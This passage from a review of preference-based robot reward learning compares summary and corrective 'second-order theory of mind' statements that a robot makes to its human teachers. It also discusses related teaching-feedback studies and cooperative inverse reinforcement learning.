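Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing the statement. A summary statement (their "mean statement") expresses the average of the robot's belief and is the same whoever is watching. A corrective statement (their "ToM-2 statement") depends on what the robot thinks the teacher thinks it believes. "ToM-2" stands for second-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what somebody else thinks you believe. To choose a corrective statement, the robot considers only statements that fit its whole belief and picks the one that removes the most from its estimate of what the teacher thinks it believes.

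In their two-dimensional example, the drift is 2 bits. The summary statement repays 0.68 bits and the corrective one repays all 2. The partner's picture of the dish robot gives the same figures:

- **Summary statement.** The robot's average belief lies in the middle of its 45 degrees. To express it, the robot could show a low, stacked trajectory as better than a high one that leaves the dish about 0.4 of the way off the stack. Most of the people in the partner's picture would agree, so the statement removes only candidates more than 90 degrees from the average. This leaves 112.5 of the 180 degrees, and log₂(180/112.5) is 0.68.
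- **Corrective statement.** The robot shows a low, unstacked trajectory as better than a high, stacked one. This leaves the partner with exactly the robot's 45 degrees.

The corrective statement is more precise, but a person might easily misread it. Because the robot has marked a movement that leaves a dish off the stack as the better one, its partner could conclude that it has forgotten about stacking. With a linear reward, the robot could express the same trade-off using a less extreme pair of movements, closer to what it has learned. For example, it could show a dish carried low and placed slightly off the stack as better than one carried slightly higher and stacked.

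### Four teachers in simulation

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated robots with 10 to 30 features and averaged the results over 50 trials. In one version, the robot chose the comparison that split its own belief most evenly. In the others, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. Each teacher updated their picture of what the robot knew only from their own comparisons and any statements the robot made at the start of their turn, except in one version that kept all four pictures exactly up to date as a benchmark.

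The table gives the approximate number of rounds the robot needed to reach an alignment of 0.8. The second column applies the reported rates to a robot with 20 features.

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds per feature | Rounds with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers with up-to-date pictures | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers with drift, no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers with drift, corrective statements | 0.95 | 19 |

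Perfectly informed teachers needed half as many rounds as the robot. With 20 features, drift reduced the savings from 16 rounds to 10, and corrective statements restored about three of the six lost rounds. Summary statements helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than saying nothing. A summary statement rules out only candidates more than 90 degrees from the robot's average, and a teacher who has already narrowed down the candidates has few of these left.

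Even the teachers with drift did better than the robot. But these were ideal teachers who could use any comparison, even one a real task would not allow. The robot's estimate of each teacher's picture was also exact by design, which favours corrective statements just as Habibian and colleagues' simulated person favoured revealing questions.

### The study with 101 people

The participants, recruited online, taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They could see a picture of the correct arrangement. In each round, they built two arrangements and marked the better one. Each part of the study lasted 16 rounds, and the participant and a simulated co-teacher switched every two rounds. The co-teacher always knew the robot's belief, and the participant never saw what the co-teacher taught.

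Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, which used no statements, summary statements and corrective statements. In the two conditions with statements, the robot made one before each of the participant's rounds, and the participant had to put it in their own words or answer "not sure" before continuing. The instructions and the interface were the same for both kinds of statement.

The table shows the advantage of corrective statements as an effect size, which is the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

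| Corrective statements compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed in the participant's own rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.038) |
| Summary statements | 0.24 (p = 0.018) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

These effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means about 62 percent of people did better with corrective statements, and an effect of 0.07 means about 53 percent did.

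Corrective statements led to the best final alignment, but they were not significantly better than summary statements on regret in the rounds that participants taught. The regret measure is closer to what the statements were for, since it leaves out the co-teacher's half of the rounds. Alignment also includes all the robot's uncertainty about the weights, while regret includes only uncertainty that would change where the robot puts the objects. Mirenzi and Admoni do not report how much alignment improved in the participants' own rounds, so it isn't clear whether the mixed result comes from the rounds included or the kind of uncertainty measured.

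The corrective statements may also have addressed mistakes that people weren't making. To estimate a person's picture of what it had learned, the robot assumed that people learned from their own comparisons exactly as it did and fully absorbed every statement. Someone who had forgotten an earlier round would have a different picture. A summary statement doesn't depend on this estimate, so it may work better with people than it did in the simulations.

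The researchers planned only the comparisons in the table, so they do not report whether summary statements were better than none. Participants also rated how much the robot had learned about each object. These ratings could show whether the statements corrected participants' beliefs about what the robot had learned, but the paper doesn't give them. It also doesn't analyse two other parts of the study in which the robot chose the comparisons. The study's results from human participants therefore don't yet support the claim that teachers need half as many rounds.

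### Does feedback make people better teachers?

*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) points out that feedback chosen only for information gain can lead a teacher to repeat things the learner has already mastered. The same researchers tested a solution in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), in which people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. The cards also differed in shape, number and fill.

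A teacher with this rule in mind may keep placing red and blue cards without showing that shape doesn't matter. The learner watched for this pattern, and when it seemed likely that the teacher had misjudged what it knew, it said what the teacher seemed to be teaching and which other rule was still possible. Here the teacher may think the learner knows more than it does. Mirenzi and Admoni's account of drift covers only the opposite mistake, in which the teacher thinks the learner knows less than it does.

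The analysis covered 30 people, who each taught three versions of the learner. They placed more informative cards after these two-part statements than after the ordinary confidence statements of either comparison learner (p < 0.003 for each). They also rated the two-part feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that they understood the learner, and they placed just as many unnecessary cards after the learner had learned the rule, although they could earn a bonus for stopping at the right time. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught better without necessarily noticing.

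Feedback seems to help most when it would change what the person teaches next. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest bin, and objects further away belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one version, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted was correct before the teacher showed it the right one.

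If the learner started out strongly expecting every object to go in the closest bin, this feedback led people to teach the shape rule more, and the learner did better. If it started with no such bias, the feedback gave people a more accurate picture of what the learner knew but didn't improve its learning. If the learner couldn't perceive shape at all, people with feedback gave more examples before realising the task was impossible. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it wouldn't explain why only the biased learner benefited.

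People also have to recognise the feedback. When a real robot gave feedback only by looking towards the bin it expected, nine of 17 people understood why it looked there. The robot learned better from those nine when it gave feedback, but not from the other eight.

### One reward for both

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general reason for a person to choose comparisons that teach the robot, and for the robot to spend time correcting the person's beliefs about what it has learned. The paper describes a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows its parameters, θ. The rules don't reward teaching or learning directly, so each is worth doing only if it leads to more reward later.

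In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who thought only about their own turn would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

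They also prove that the two players can do as well as possible if their choices depend only on the current situation, the robot's belief and, for the person, θ. So the person's best move may change with what the robot believes. In the game, the person can work out this belief because they know what the robot believed at the start and see everything it sees, but the partner who was out of the room can't. The solution also assumes that both players can agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say is not feasible with real people.

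A robot that knows it is being taught can learn more from the same comparison. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game solvable and removed the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In its solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets their actions as teaching, which earns the person more reward.

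Mirenzi and Admoni's robot learns from which option a teacher prefers in a pair, but not from the teacher's choice of that pair. In the dish example, if a teacher uses A and prefers low, the robot keeps 90 degrees. However, a teacher who cared more about a low height than about stacking would have had a better comparison available. A robot that assumed teachers always pick the best comparison could rule out those preferences too, keep only 45 degrees, and gain 2 bits from A instead of 1. But a real teacher with those preferences may not have thought of the better comparison, and the robot would then rule out what they actually want.

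### What carries over to questions the robot chooses

Both approaches assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the person and the robot use the same features, and that the person's preferences stay fixed. In both, the person learns about the robot from pairs of trajectories. The geometry of comparisons also applies to both, and it extends beyond trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people are perfectly consistent, demonstrations and emergency stops can narrow down the weights in the same way as comparisons.

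The 101 participants had a picture of the answer, but people outside the study won't always know the goal in advance. To answer a question, a person only has to recognise the better of two movements, while building a useful comparison requires them to know what they want and imagine two movements that would express it. Somebody who doesn't yet know what they want may find out from the robot's questions, and would have little to gain from choosing the comparisons.

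When a robot chooses its own questions, drift in the person's idea of what it knows does not slow its learning, because the robot scores questions against its own belief. But Habibian and colleagues' model assumes that the person has seen every question, and the partner who was out would not have. A robot could separately estimate what each family member thinks it knows and choose its revealing questions for whoever is answering, but nobody has tested this.

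An understanding statement also marks which option the robot favours, whereas question A shows only that it is considering both low and high. From the statement, the person can see that the robot has learned the wrong height and correct it with their next comparison. The robot doesn't need an answer to the statement, so it can choose the pair solely to correct the person's idea of what it has learned, without a trade-off weight. However, statements take the person's time and attention, and they risk anchoring the person.
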